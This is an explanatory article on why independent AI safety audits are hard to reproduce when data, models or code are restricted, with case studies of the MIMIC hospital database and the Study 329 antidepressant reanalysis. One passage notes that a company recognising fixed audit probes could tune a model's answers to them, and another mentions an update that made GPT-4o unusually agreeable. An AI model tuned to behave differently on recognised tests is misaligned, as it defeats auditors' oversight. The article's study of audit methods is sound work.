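# Credentialed Data Access and the Reproducibility of Independent AI Safety Audits

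## What it takes to repeat an audit when the evidence is restricted

An independent AI safety audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of claims about it, by people who did not build it. Auditors may send a chatbot dangerous requests and count how often it complies, compare a hospital algorithm's predictions with what happened to the patients, or read a company's internal records to see whether it followed its own safety policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for rigorous outside scrutiny of leading developers "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Under the broader definition above, a university researcher who tests a public product with no special access is also auditing it.

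Readers must take an audit's result on trust unless someone else can repeat the work, either by reproducing the result or by replicating it. Reproducing a result means getting it again from the same data and method. Replicating it means testing the same claim with new data or an independently built method. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the terms in nearly the same way, but Vilhuber (2023) warns in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality* that some fields reverse the two definitions.

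Reproduction catches slips in the calculation and choices that the authors forgot to report. It does not catch a mistake that both teams share. As the National Academies point out, a second researcher who runs the same faulty code will get the same wrong answer. Open code at least lets others look for the fault. One attempt to reproduce some economic results exposed errors in a statistics program that many researchers used. Replication tests the claim itself, but when it fails, somebody has to find out why, and the reason may not be an error.

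Secrecy hinders reproduction more in AI auditing than in economics. Vilhuber notes that economists who cannot check a finding on one confidential dataset can often test it on another, since many countries keep similar wage records. AI auditors often lack this option because an audit's claim concerns one company's product at one moment, and there may be no other copy to test.

### What a second team needs

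To reproduce an audit, a second team needs the data or test questions, the same version of the system, the code and scoring rules, enough computing power, and permission to publish what it finds, and it may lack any of these.

Work based on confidential data can still be repeated if someone other than the original author can get access to the data. Vilhuber checks code and data for the American Economic Association's journals, and in 2021 his team signed confidentiality or data use agreements (contracts on what a person may do with restricted data) for 48 manuscripts. He argues that the label "confidential" matters less than how many people could get access. In October 2021, 1,042 researchers were working on active projects with US Census Bureau data in secure federal centers, whereas only a handful of people have ever seen eBay's transaction records. He hypothesizes that one independent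 researcher with the means to check may be enough to keep authors careful, which is plausible, but he does not test it. Access can also lapse. The property company Zillow stopped taking new requests for its housing records in July 2021. Large databases also keep growing, so the same query may return different data a year later.

The same version of the system is often harder to get, because companies retire old models to save the money it takes to keep them running. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found 20,575 that used a closed model (one whose inner workings the company keeps private) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, the companies had shut down at least one of the closed models used in 34.3% of those papers, and all of them in 1,348 papers. Only 14% of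 the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in the original study were gone at a recheck, some of them only a month after the measurements.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then rolled it back within four days, all without changing the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, looked for such shifts in 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names over two months. They recorded the code that OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the configuration behind it. Although the request never varied, the number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223. These differences do not prove that the model's behavior changed,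 because OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, and a new code need not mean a different answer. But outsiders cannot use the code to show that two teams tested the same model.

Missing code and scoring rules can hinder a repeat audit as much as a missing model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on ten models. The code for one benchmark cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the scoring program received nothing. Correcting this and letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Several other faults had similarly large effects. One, a problem with formatting markers in the prompts, affected four of the ten models and was associated with a median gap of 81.3 points between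 them and their peers. Other choices matter a lot for one model but little for most. The rule for extracting the answer from the text changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median affected model's by only 1.3. Without the code, a second team cannot tell whether such choices had a large or small effect on the original scores.

Having the code does not guarantee that a study can be reproduced either. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 18 studies that used OpenAI models and had shared their materials. Five were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced two of those five and could not fully reproduce any.

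Repeating an audit takes labor and computing power. The *American Journal of Political Science* contracts with a university to rerun the analysis in every article before publication. According to the National Academies, each rerun takes about eight hours, and only 8 of the first 116 succeeded on the first attempt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists time and computing costs among the main limits on repeating a company's tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. It adds that some techniques would reveal company secrets and that a model's answers vary from run to run.

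Permission to publish is the easiest of these needs to overlook. Developers usually show outsiders internal material under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and Brundage and colleagues write that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Researchers who go ahead without a contract may face legal claims over copyright or a breach of the terms of service, a risk described in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) by NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency. Companies also promise little in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's policy 25% on replication by third parties. The policy made no explicit commitment to have any test replicated, except as part of deeper assessments that an internal OpenAI group might request.

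### Twelve harmful answers or twenty-two

Suppose an auditor sends 400 dangerous requests to a chatbot and judges 12 of the answers (3.0%) harmful. A second team sends 400 requests and finds 22 harmful answers (5.5%). The second rate is nearly double the first, which raises the question of whether the first audit was wrong.

Not necessarily. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic, which treats each set of prompts as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible prompts. For a rate $p$ from $n$ independent prompts, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It comes to 0.85 percentage points for the first team and 1.14 for the second. The z-score divides the gap between the two rates by their combined standard error:

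$$z = \frac{0.055 - 0.030}{\sqrt{\frac{0.030 \times 0.970}{400} + \frac{0.055 \times 0.945}{400}}} \approx 1.75$$

The two-sided p-value is about 0.08, meaning that if the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 8 times in 100. This is above the usual cut-off of 5 in 100, so chance could explain the difference, but that doesn't prove the rates are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.3 to +5.3 percentage points, so a real and worrying difference is also possible.

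Each team would need roughly 1,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. A remedy that needs fewer prompts is to use the same 400 and compare the answers one by one, which Miller recommends because it removes the variation between easy and hard questions. This requires the prompt-by-prompt results, because the same totals can produce different z-scores. Suppose all 12 prompts that drew harmful answers the first time do so again, along with 10 new ones. The paired z-score is then about 3.2, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If none of the original 12 draws a harmful answer again but 22 other prompts do, the z-score is about 1.7.

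If the prompts are secret, the second team has to write its own, which may be more provoking. Running thousands more would only make it more certain that two different tests give different rates. Outsiders also couldn't check the first team's margin of error. If its 400 prompts were 40 scenarios reworded ten times each, they would carry less information than 400 independent prompts, and Miller found that correcting for such groups can triple the standard error.

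Even if the second team has the prompts, the company may have changed the model since the first audit. A paired z-score of 3.2 would then show only that something differed. A failed repeat normally means that the original claim was wrong or that the methods did not match. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that when a system can change, outsiders also cannot rule out that the change caused the failure. They propose that companies run models on hardware that signs a record of the exact weights and settings behind each answer, which would work only if the company took part. Outsiders could instead compare a model's behavior over time on a fixed set of probes, but that gives a probability rather than proof, and a company that recognized the probes could tune the model's answers to them.

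Audits of systems that assign risk scores often report an AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate two groups, instead of a simple rate. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If a hospital's warning system has an AUROC of 0.8, there is an 80% chance that a randomly chosen patient who later falls ill received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who stays well.

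### Why the evidence is restricted

Owners of data and models restrict access for three main reasons, and a safeguard that suits one of them can be useless for another.

Records that describe people raise privacy concerns. In an example from NTIA, an auditor testing a lending system for discrimination may need the personal data of loan applicants. The natural safeguards are de-identification (removing or altering details so that records no longer readily identify a person) and a check that the published results do not identify anyone. Vilhuber adds that each new use of a dataset slightly reduces the privacy of the people in it. If so, repeating an audit reduces their privacy further.

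Disclosing trade secrets harms the company, and removing names does not prevent this. A confidentiality agreement is more suitable, as is redaction, which removes information from a report before publication. The company can also let researchers query a model without giving them a copy. Many trade secrets lose their value as a model ages, so the company could in principle release the evidence later.

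Some evidence is restricted because it could be misused. A list of prompts that reliably gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot would be useful to anyone who wants the weapon. Brundage and colleagues report that developers already withhold details of their chemical and biological threat scenarios for this reason. A contract offers little protection once such a list has leaked, so it is sensible to vet the few people who see it and to publish the scores without the prompts.

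An outsider usually cannot tell which of these reasons explains a particular gap. A company might cite safety to withhold a passage that is merely embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

### Forms of access

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing there are several well-tried arrangements.

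| Form of access | How it works | Who can repeat the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone takes a copy | Anyone with the skill and the computing power |
| Credentialed download | People who prove their identity or training and sign terms of use take a copy | Anyone who qualifies |
| Secure research environment | Approved researchers work on a controlled computer system and cannot take the data away | Other approved researchers, while the data and code remain there |
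| Remote query | Researchers send in code, and the data owner runs it and returns the output | Anyone whose code the owner agrees to run |
| On-site work | Researchers travel to a room that the owner controls | People who can get a place and make the journey |

The medical archive PhysioNet lets credentialed users download some hospital records. The UK Data Service offers several forms of access, described in its *Access levels and conditions*. Anyone can access its open data without registering, while its most sensitive collections require training, accreditation, an approved project and a countersignature from the researcher's institution. Archives often assess such requests using *The Five Safes*, a framework that covers the project, the people, the data, the setting and the outputs.

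Tighter control makes certain kinds of checking harder. Remote query lets the owner vet every line of code, but Shen and Vilhuber, in *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data*, note that it slows exploratory work, which is how an auditor tends to find what nobody thought to look for. In one Statistics Canada system, researchers must use a single software package and never see the records. Remote query can also expose sensitive details if an attacker combines many overlapping queries. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), however, describes techniques that could let an owner keep the only copy of a dataset and still prove facts about it, such as whether an earlier experiment had used it. A second team could then confirm that it was working on the same data. On-site rules can also be inconvenient. To check one paper on Swedish prison records, Vilhuber had to be in Europe,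 although the records sat on a remote server.

An auditor's access to an AI model can range from sending it prompts to inspecting its weights, and the access needed depends on what the auditor is testing. NTIA suggests that inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination, while judging what a malicious user could do with a stolen model may require far more access.

Access arrangements with the same name can differ greatly, so it is more useful to ask who gets in, what they see, what they may publish, and what others can repeat. Even an arrangement that admits many teams, shows them everything, and lets them publish freely can leave others with nothing to rerun.

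## MIMIC: hospital records open to trained and registered researchers

MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a series of databases of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prepare the records and release them through PhysioNet, the archive they manage. Anyone who passes an identity check, completes a course and signs an agreement can download a copy. Lack of access to the data therefore rarely stops a second team from repeating a MIMIC study, which makes other obstacles to reproducing it easier to see.

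The idea of sharing patient data predates MIMIC. According to *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, a summary of an MIT conference, researchers in the 1980s normally kept their data to themselves. Roger Mark, who later co-founded PhysioNet, needed heart recordings to develop software for patient monitors. His team collected its own at the Boston hospital, added more than 100,000 annotations and shared the result. Other groups competed for the best results on it, and the collection eventually became part of a federal requirement for evaluating commercial algorithms. PhysioNet dates from 1999 and now has more than 250,000 registered users in over 180 countries.

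*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the current version, 3.1. That version covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 stays in intensive care. The records include vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and billing codes. Linked collections add chest X-rays, discharge summaries and radiology reports.

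### Disguising the patients

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, a hospital may share patient records with outsiders if it removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, locations and serial numbers. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) explains how the MIMIC team does this. Each patient and each hospitalization gets a random number in place of the real one. All of a patient's dates move by the same random number of days, to between 2100 and 2200. This preserves the length of each stay, but two patients admitted in "2130" may have arrived years apart. Researchers learn only the three-year window in which a patient was really treated. The database puts everyone over 89 in a single age group and records a death only if it came within a year of the patient's last discharge.

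Free text is harder to clean, because a name can turn up anywhere in a doctor's note. The team runs two programs over the notes and replaces whatever either one flags with three underscores. It also deletes the social history and discharge instructions from every discharge summary, because those sections carried a higher risk of identifying someone. An auditor studying how a model uses facts about a patient's home life will therefore find few of them in these notes.

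The hospital's ethics board approved sharing the records and waived patient consent. The team cannot publish the full build process because it contains sensitive patient information, so outsiders cannot check every step of the preparation. They can reproduce analyses of the released files, but they have to trust the curators for the earlier steps.

### From application to download

An applicant opens a PhysioNet account and fills in a form about themselves and their research. According to MIMIC's access instructions, students and postdoctoral researchers must name a supervisor as a reference. Anyone else whom the staff could not easily find on an employer's website must also name a reference, who can be a colleague. PhysioNet's staff then check that the applicant is a real person with a legitimate interest in the data. ORCID (2022), an organization that gives researchers permanent identifiers,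 reported that the staff were reviewing about 350 applications a week and that a linked ORCID record sped up the check.

The training requires separate approval. Applicants take a free online course on research with human data and upload the full report of their results. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV v2.0* page lists the modules, which include privacy, the history of research ethics, HIPAA and conflicts of interest. After receiving both approvals, applicants sign the agreement for the dataset and either download the files or work on them through a cloud service.

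PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* puts the usual wait for approval at one to two weeks, but it can be much longer. PhysioNet (2022) warned that April of delays of up to 45 days, and PhysioNet's *Latest News* announced "significant delays" in June 2026 after staffing changes in the research group. Every user needs individual approval, so a professor may not pass a copy of the data to a class or even to the rest of a research team.

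Two teams with access can confirm that they hold the same data, which users of many restricted datasets can't do. PhysioNet never alters a published version, and a download tool it released in November 2026 compares every file with a published checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. The version number still matters because version 3.0 accidentally changed the codes for some laboratory tests, which were corrected in version 3.1 less than three months later. A script written for one version could select the wrong test in the other without any warning.

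### The promises a user makes

PhysioNet's agreement for credentialed data has ten terms. Users promise not to try to identify any person or institution in the records, not to share access with anyone, to keep the files physically and electronically secure, and to use them only for lawful scientific research. They must also promptly report the location of any detail they find that might identify someone, so the curators evidently expect their software to miss some of these details. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's obligations continue afterward.

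To support reproducibility rather than privacy, one term of the agreement requires users who openly publish results to put the code that produced them in a repository open to other researchers. The agreement sets no deadline for this and names no penalty.

None of the ten terms gives PhysioNet or the hospital the right to approve a paper before publication. But authors cannot print a real clinical note or image without the patient's explicit consent, and PhysioNet suggests using synthetic examples instead. A dataset derived from MIMIC, such as notes annotated by an auditor, can be shared only under the same agreement as the original.

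PhysioNet has four access levels, and most of its collections sit in the first.

| Level | What a user must do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Follow the license | Software and data with little privacy risk |
| Restricted | Register and sign an agreement | More sensitive data that does not call for vetting each user |
| Credentialed | Pass the identity check and sign an agreement; MIMIC also requires the course | Sensitive de-identified clinical records |
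| Contributor review | Be credentialed, sign an agreement and get the data contributor to approve a project plan | Data available only for specified research uses |

The PhysioNet agreement for restricted data contains mostly the same promises as the credentialed one, including the duty to share code. Credentialing adds some assurance about who is making them. Contributor review affects critics much more than credentialing does, because the people who supplied the data judge the project itself. Anyone who wanted to check their published findings would need their consent.

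### Rebuilding 38 experiments

In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tested whether researchers with the data could rebuild studies from their published descriptions. All three had helped create MIMIC, so few people were better placed to succeed.

They looked at papers from January 2015 to March 2017 and found 328 studies that used the database. Of these, 27 presented a model that predicted which patients would die, a standard exercise in the field, and they found nine more in reference lists. They dropped six papers that relied on waveform recordings or gave no AUROC, and two whose rules for choosing patients were too complex to reproduce. The remaining 28 papers reported 38 experiments, which varied in the patients included, the hours of data used and the definition of the outcome, such as death in hospital, within 30 days or within a year.

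For each experiment, the team wrote code to select the patients the paper described. It started with four exclusions it considered basic to any such study: patients under 15, invalid records, organ-donor accounts and stays of under four hours. It then compared its patient count and mortality rate with the published figures. The team did not contact the original authors because it wanted to know what a reader could do with the paper alone.

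The paper reports that in half of the experiments the team's group of patients was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. Its tables show 17 of 38, or 45%. Another seven matched exactly, but these were easy to match. Four used a fixed set of 4,000 patients that PhysioNet had released for a 2012 competition. In the other three, the original authors had drawn a random sample of a stated size, so the team only had to draw the same number. Without these seven, 17 of the remaining 31 experiments, more than half, differed by at least 25%.

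When the rebuilt groups didn't match the published sizes, they were usually too large, as one would expect if papers leave out some of the filters used. The largest difference was 11,767 patients. Ghassemi and colleagues (2015) had reported 10,202, and the rebuilt group had 21,969. Even simple criteria did not guarantee a match. Celi and colleagues (2012) reported 1,400 patients with acute kidney injury, a group defined by a single diagnosis code, but the team found 4,741.

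A reconstructed study could match the original's patient count closely and still cover a different population. The paper describes its reconstruction of Hug and Szolovits (2009) as one of the most faithful, with 10,696 patients against the original 10,066, and credits the detailed description in Hug's doctoral thesis. Yet the paper's table gives a death rate of 17.0% in the original and 6.35% in the reconstruction. Either the two groups contained different people or the two teams counted deaths differently.

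### Why the data were not enough

The papers left out many small decisions, often including the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counted as an adult, and how to handle patients who returned to intensive care. Some decisions probably seemed too obvious to mention. Several studies of deaths in the year after discharge had much lower death rates than the reconstructions, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that the original researchers excluded patients who died in the hospital but did not report doing so.

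Wording that looks precise can also have two meanings. A study of "medical intensive care patients" might include everyone whose bed was in that unit, or everyone under the care of its doctors, and some patients belong to only one of these groups. "Excluded patients missing data" is ambiguous, and a clearer criterion would be "included patients with at least one heart rate observation." Code would have settled all of these questions, but it was available for only 3 of the 28 papers.

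The team also trained two standard models on each rebuilt group: logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Without any tuning, logistic regression equaled or beat the best published AUROC in 64% of cases and gradient boosting did so in 82%. The comparison is mostly between different sets of patients, and outcomes are easier to predict for some patients than for others, so these results don't show that the original researchers built poor models.

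The four experiments on the fixed set of 4,000 patients come closest to a fair comparison. Their published AUROCs ran from 0.818 to 0.860, and gradient boosting scored 0.846. The gap between the published score and gradient boosting never exceeded 0.03 in these experiments, but it reached 0.19 in others. Four experiments are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that the choice and preparation of the data accounted for a good part of the apparent differences between models. Two auditors could likewise test the same mortality model on the same hospital's records and publish different scores because one of them excluded short stays.

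Some of the mismatch may come from the reconstruction. The team worked in MIMIC-III, while some of the original studies had used its predecessor, MIMIC-II. The two versions took admission times from different hospital systems, which can move a patient across a length-of-stay cutoff, and MIMIC-II included ready-made severity scores that MIMIC-III lacks. Johnson and colleagues call these differences minor. Many of the papers also predicted death only as a quick check on some other method, so their authors may have seen little reason to describe that prediction at length.

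### Shared code

The paper recommends standard benchmark datasets and a common stock of open code. The MIT group had already begun collecting such code in the MIMIC Code Repository, a public set of scripts that turn the raw tables into clinical concepts such as blood gas results, ventilator settings and treatment with drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers who use the shared script for ventilation don't have to invent their own definition, and readers can look up the one they used. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues report that the group has adapted much of this code for MIMIC-IV and has released the complete source code for one published study as a template. Users also report faults in the database through the repository.

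It cannot supply the decisions specific to each study, so authors still have to publish their own code. More of them seem to do so now. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, reviewed 86 intensive-care studies that combined at least two types of data, such as notes and X-rays, and found that 34 (40%) had shared code, compared with 11% in the 2017 paper. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer review covers a different kind of study and is not limited to MIMIC. It therefore does not measure how many MIMIC users keep their promise to publish code. Shared materials are also often too incomplete to run, as Angermeir and colleagues found with software studies.

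### Testing a company's model on real notes

Language models have made the ban on sharing access harder to apply, because a researcher who pastes a discharge summary into a chatbot sends it to another company. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) prohibited sending the data to services such as ChatGPT. It suggested alternatives from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, on the condition that researchers using Microsoft's service opted out of human review.

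PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 2025) strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own equipment, and names no acceptable services. Anyone who uses an outside service must make sure that it stores none of the data, and should verify that the company does not train on the data or let its staff read it. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because the service may still log or cache data internally. It says that it cannot verify any company's practices, and that researchers should not use a service whose practices are unclear. The notice is not entirely consistent, because it first says that the agreement prohibits sending data through a company's programming interface and then explains how to do so responsibly. A cautious university lawyer might therefore treat the practice as prohibited.

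MIMIC's discharge summaries are nearly ideal for testing how often a company's model leaves out a drug allergy when it summarizes a hospital stay. If the company has released the model's weights, an auditor can run the model locally, and any other credentialed team can repeat the test on the same notes.

If the model runs only on the company's servers, the auditor needs the company to agree to keep none of the data. The auditor can rarely confirm that the company complies, and has to trust the company under audit with the patients' privacy. The company would have no logs in which to look up the failures, so the auditor would hold the only record of the model's inputs and outputs. That record should also be handled under PhysioNet's terms, because the model's summaries may repeat parts of the notes. The public report could give the error rate and a made-up example, but not the note that the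 model misread. Testing on synthetic notes would avoid these problems, but it would only show how the model handles invented patients, whose records are probably tidier than real ones.

A ban on retention helps the audit in one way, because a company that stores nothing cannot train its next model on the test. But MIMIC has circulated for years, and an auditor may be unable to tell whether a model was already trained on it. In 2022 the MIMIC team withdrew 15,748 patients from the public release to keep as an internal test set, and it later changed which patients it holds back. Those records could provide a cleaner test, but only the team could run it, so outsiders would again have to trust results they could not check.

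### Many users, one hospital

The strongest argument for the MIMIC design is that critics don't need the cooperation of the researchers they criticize. Johnson and colleagues needed neither data nor permission from any of the 28 research teams. Users also find faults in the database itself, and version 3.1 consists largely of fixes for bugs they reported.

Open access did not by itself make authors careful. Vilhuber hypothesized that one independent researcher able to check the work may be enough to make them so. The researchers behind hundreds of MIMIC studies could have checked, yet 25 of the 28 papers came without code. Perhaps the authors knew that hardly anyone would check. Rebuilding someone else's group of patients is slow and brings little credit.

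University researchers can meet the entry requirements easily, but a journalist or an independent auditor may struggle to supply a suitable reference or to show that the work is scientific research. Mark had wanted such data to be open to "essentially the entire world community of research people", but access now also depends on country. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) announced that, to comply with a US Justice Department rule, the platform was blocking certain controlled datasets for users located in or affiliated with China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela. The announcement does not list the datasets. If they include the main clinical ones, the loss is considerable, since 25 of the 86 studies in the review by Yang and colleagues had a first author based in China.

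Researchers with access to MIMIC all study records from the same Boston hospital, so even a hundred teams confirming a result on it would not show whether the result holds elsewhere. Mușat, Păduraru and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Models in Sepsis Outcome Prediction for ICU Patients*, found that 11 of 19 studies relied on MIMIC or eICU, another American database on PhysioNet, and they warn about single-hospital data and the lack of testing elsewhere. Researchers can address this by replicating results on other databases, such as eICU, which covers 208 US hospitals, and similar ones from Amsterdam, Bern and Zhejiang in China. However, auditing an algorithm already in use at a particular hospital requires that hospital's own records.

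The privacy of the 364,627 patients, who were not asked for consent, depends partly on users keeping the agreements they sign. PhysioNet knows who its users are and can end their agreements, but it has little means of seeing what they do with files on their own computers. If a user tried to identify a patient or shared a copy of the data, PhysioNet would probably find out only if someone reported it. A secure research environment would let the data's owner monitor users more closely, but every later check of their results would depend on the owner.

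## Study 329: a drug trial re-analysed under controlled access

PhysioNet's staff check who a MIMIC user is, but they don't judge the research question, and the Boston hospital has little to lose from the answer. In drug trials, the company that sells the drug usually holds the records. In a rare case, outsiders obtained the company's records from Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, and contradicted the published result.

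SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran the trial in the 1990s at 12 psychiatric centers in the United States and Canada. For eight weeks, 275 adolescents with major depression took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi 2015, *The BMJ*). According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported data on paroxetine's use in children.

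### Getting the records

In 2013 an international group of researchers began asking companies to correct misreported trials, and offered to do it themselves if the companies would not. GSK declined to correct Study 329, maintaining that the 2001 paper "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". An outside team then re-analysed the trial and published its results in *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015).

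Le Noury and colleagues worked from three sets of records. GSK had already posted its internal study report online, including lists of each patient's side effects. It gave approved researchers the patient-level data through a remote computer system. After long negotiation, it added the case report forms, about 77,000 pages on which clinicians had recorded what happened to each patient. GSK required an analysis plan, which the team submitted in October 2013 and the company approved five weeks later.

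The remote system, which the researchers called "the periscope", gave them a single screen and a version of the statistics program R. They struggled to compare spreadsheets side by side, and could view the forms only one page at a time. They could not print pages, write notes on them, or prepare packets for several people to code independently. One person therefore had to read the forms, while a second checked the ambiguous cases. GSK's chief medical officer, Shannon, replied in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis* (2014) that he was sorry the team had had difficulty.

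Reading 93 of the 275 forms took about a thousand hours, or roughly eleven hours each. The team chose the forms of patients who had dropped out and of eight others known to have become suicidal, so the sample was not random. These forms were missing at least 1,000 pages, in no pattern the team could see.

### The same numbers, a different verdict on benefit

One of the trial's two main measures of benefit was the change in score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Chance could easily explain differences of this size (p = 0.20), and the 1.6-point gap between paroxetine and placebo was below the 4 points that the trial's protocol treated as clinically meaningful. The other main measure, the share of patients who responded to treatment, showed no significant difference either.

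These figures matched the ones in GSK's own report. The disagreement was over which outcomes counted. Keller and colleagues had reported significant results on four measures that were not in the protocol. GSK said in its report that these measures came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it, so they kept to the outcomes in the protocol. Paroxetine did not beat placebo on any of them.

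The team acknowledged that the public study report was enough for this part of the work. A reader with the protocol and the report could have reached the same conclusion without controlled access to the trial data.

### Counting the harms again

The team's count of suicidal and self-injurious behavior was much higher than the published one.

| Source | Suicidal or self-injuring patients, paroxetine (of 93) | The same, placebo (of 87) | All adverse events, paroxetine | All adverse events, placebo |
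|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 1 | 265 | 207 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 1 | 338 | 277 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 2 | 481 | 330 |

Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.21 for the counts in the 2001 paper (5 and 1 patients) and about 0.02 for those in the reanalysis (11 and 2). Le Noury and colleagues ran no such tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret them. They also named three cases that others might classify differently. If all three were paroxetine patients and were removed from the count, the p-value would rise to about 0.10. Part of the increase in cases also comes from the reanalysis covering a longer period, which included the weeks when patients tapered off the drug. The direction of the result is clear, but its exact size depends on judgments another team could make differently.

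### Why the tables were not enough

Before a side effect could appear in the 2001 paper, a clinician described it on a form, someone copied the description into a list, and a coder replaced it with a standard term. Keller and colleagues then reported only the terms that applied to more than 5% of patients.

SmithKline Beecham's coding dictionary hid the most serious events by putting suicidal behavior under "emotional lability", a label that does not distinguish a suicide attempt from a change of mood. Splitting events across several terms can also hide them. If coders spread cases of agitation over five terms, for example, a problem that affected more than 10% of patients could be left out of the paper because no single term reached the 5% reporting threshold. The 2001 paper also put psychiatric events in the same category as headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. These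 made up 77% of the category on placebo but only 47% on paroxetine, so including them hid much of the difference in psychiatric events between the groups.

The team recoded the clinicians' original descriptions with MedDRA, the dictionary that US regulators now use, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They could do most of this work without the forms, because the public report's appendix listed the descriptions. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* is therefore only partly right to say that the forms made the recategorization possible.

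The team needed the forms to find events that nobody had copied into the list. It found 50 among the 93 patients, including 23 on paroxetine, 12 of which were psychiatric. The list had missed 14% of the events on paroxetine and 13% of those on placebo, so the copying errors did not obviously favor the drug. The forms also helped the team check why patients had left the trial. The company's report gave a narrative only for patients who had serious events or left because of side effects, so a patient marked as leaving for "lack of efficacy" usually had no narrative. The company had filed six paroxetine withdrawals under "intercurrent illness" and none under suicidality. After reviewing the records, the team counted five for suicidality.

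Similarly, an AI auditor who receives a company's labels for a chatbot's answers without the answers themselves can recalculate the rate of harmful answers but can't tell whether the labels are right.

Outsiders can repeat much of the 2015 work. Le Noury and colleagues posted their coding sheets, data tables and program code, so anyone can dispute the coding terms they chose. Checking the completed case report forms would still require GSK's permission. Researchers who now request data from a GSK trial would not normally get these forms. The standard package described in *Study Sponsors GSK* includes the patient-level data and a blank case report form that explains the variables.

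### Who decides on requests now

Three bodies handle many of the requests for company trial data. The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project mostly handles Johnson & Johnson trials. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) serves a group of companies, and Vivli is a nonprofit platform with 59 data contributors. GSK has directed new requests for its data to Vivli since 2023, according to its *Patient level data sharing* (2025), and limits access to 12 months.

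The three platforms differ most in who decides on a request. YODA, the Yale project, reviews each proposal and can call in outside experts. CSDR checks that a proposal meets its requirements, then passes it to an independent panel. *Review of Requests* states that the panel's decisions cannot be appealed. Vivli's *Data Request Overview* explains that each request is reviewed under the data contributor's own rules. The same proposal can therefore succeed with one company and fail with another.

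The counts below come from Ross (2024), in *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project*, from *Metrics* (2024) for CSDR, and from Vivli (2026).

| Body | Who decides | Requests | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA, April 2024 | Yale project, with outside reviewers if needed | 385 | 368 (96%) | 2 |
| CSDR, April 2024 | Independent panel, after an initial check | 757 | 484 (64%) | 91 refused or told to resubmit; 26 failed the initial check |
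| Vivli, October 2026 | Depends on the data contributor | 2,233 | 1,054 (47%) | 281 |

These rates are not a fair ranking, because the bodies count requests at different stages and handle different trials. Few applicants are refused outright, but many give up. Researchers withdrew 865 of the requests to Vivli, three times as many as were denied. At CSDR, only 374 of the 757 proposals reached the stage where data were ready to use.

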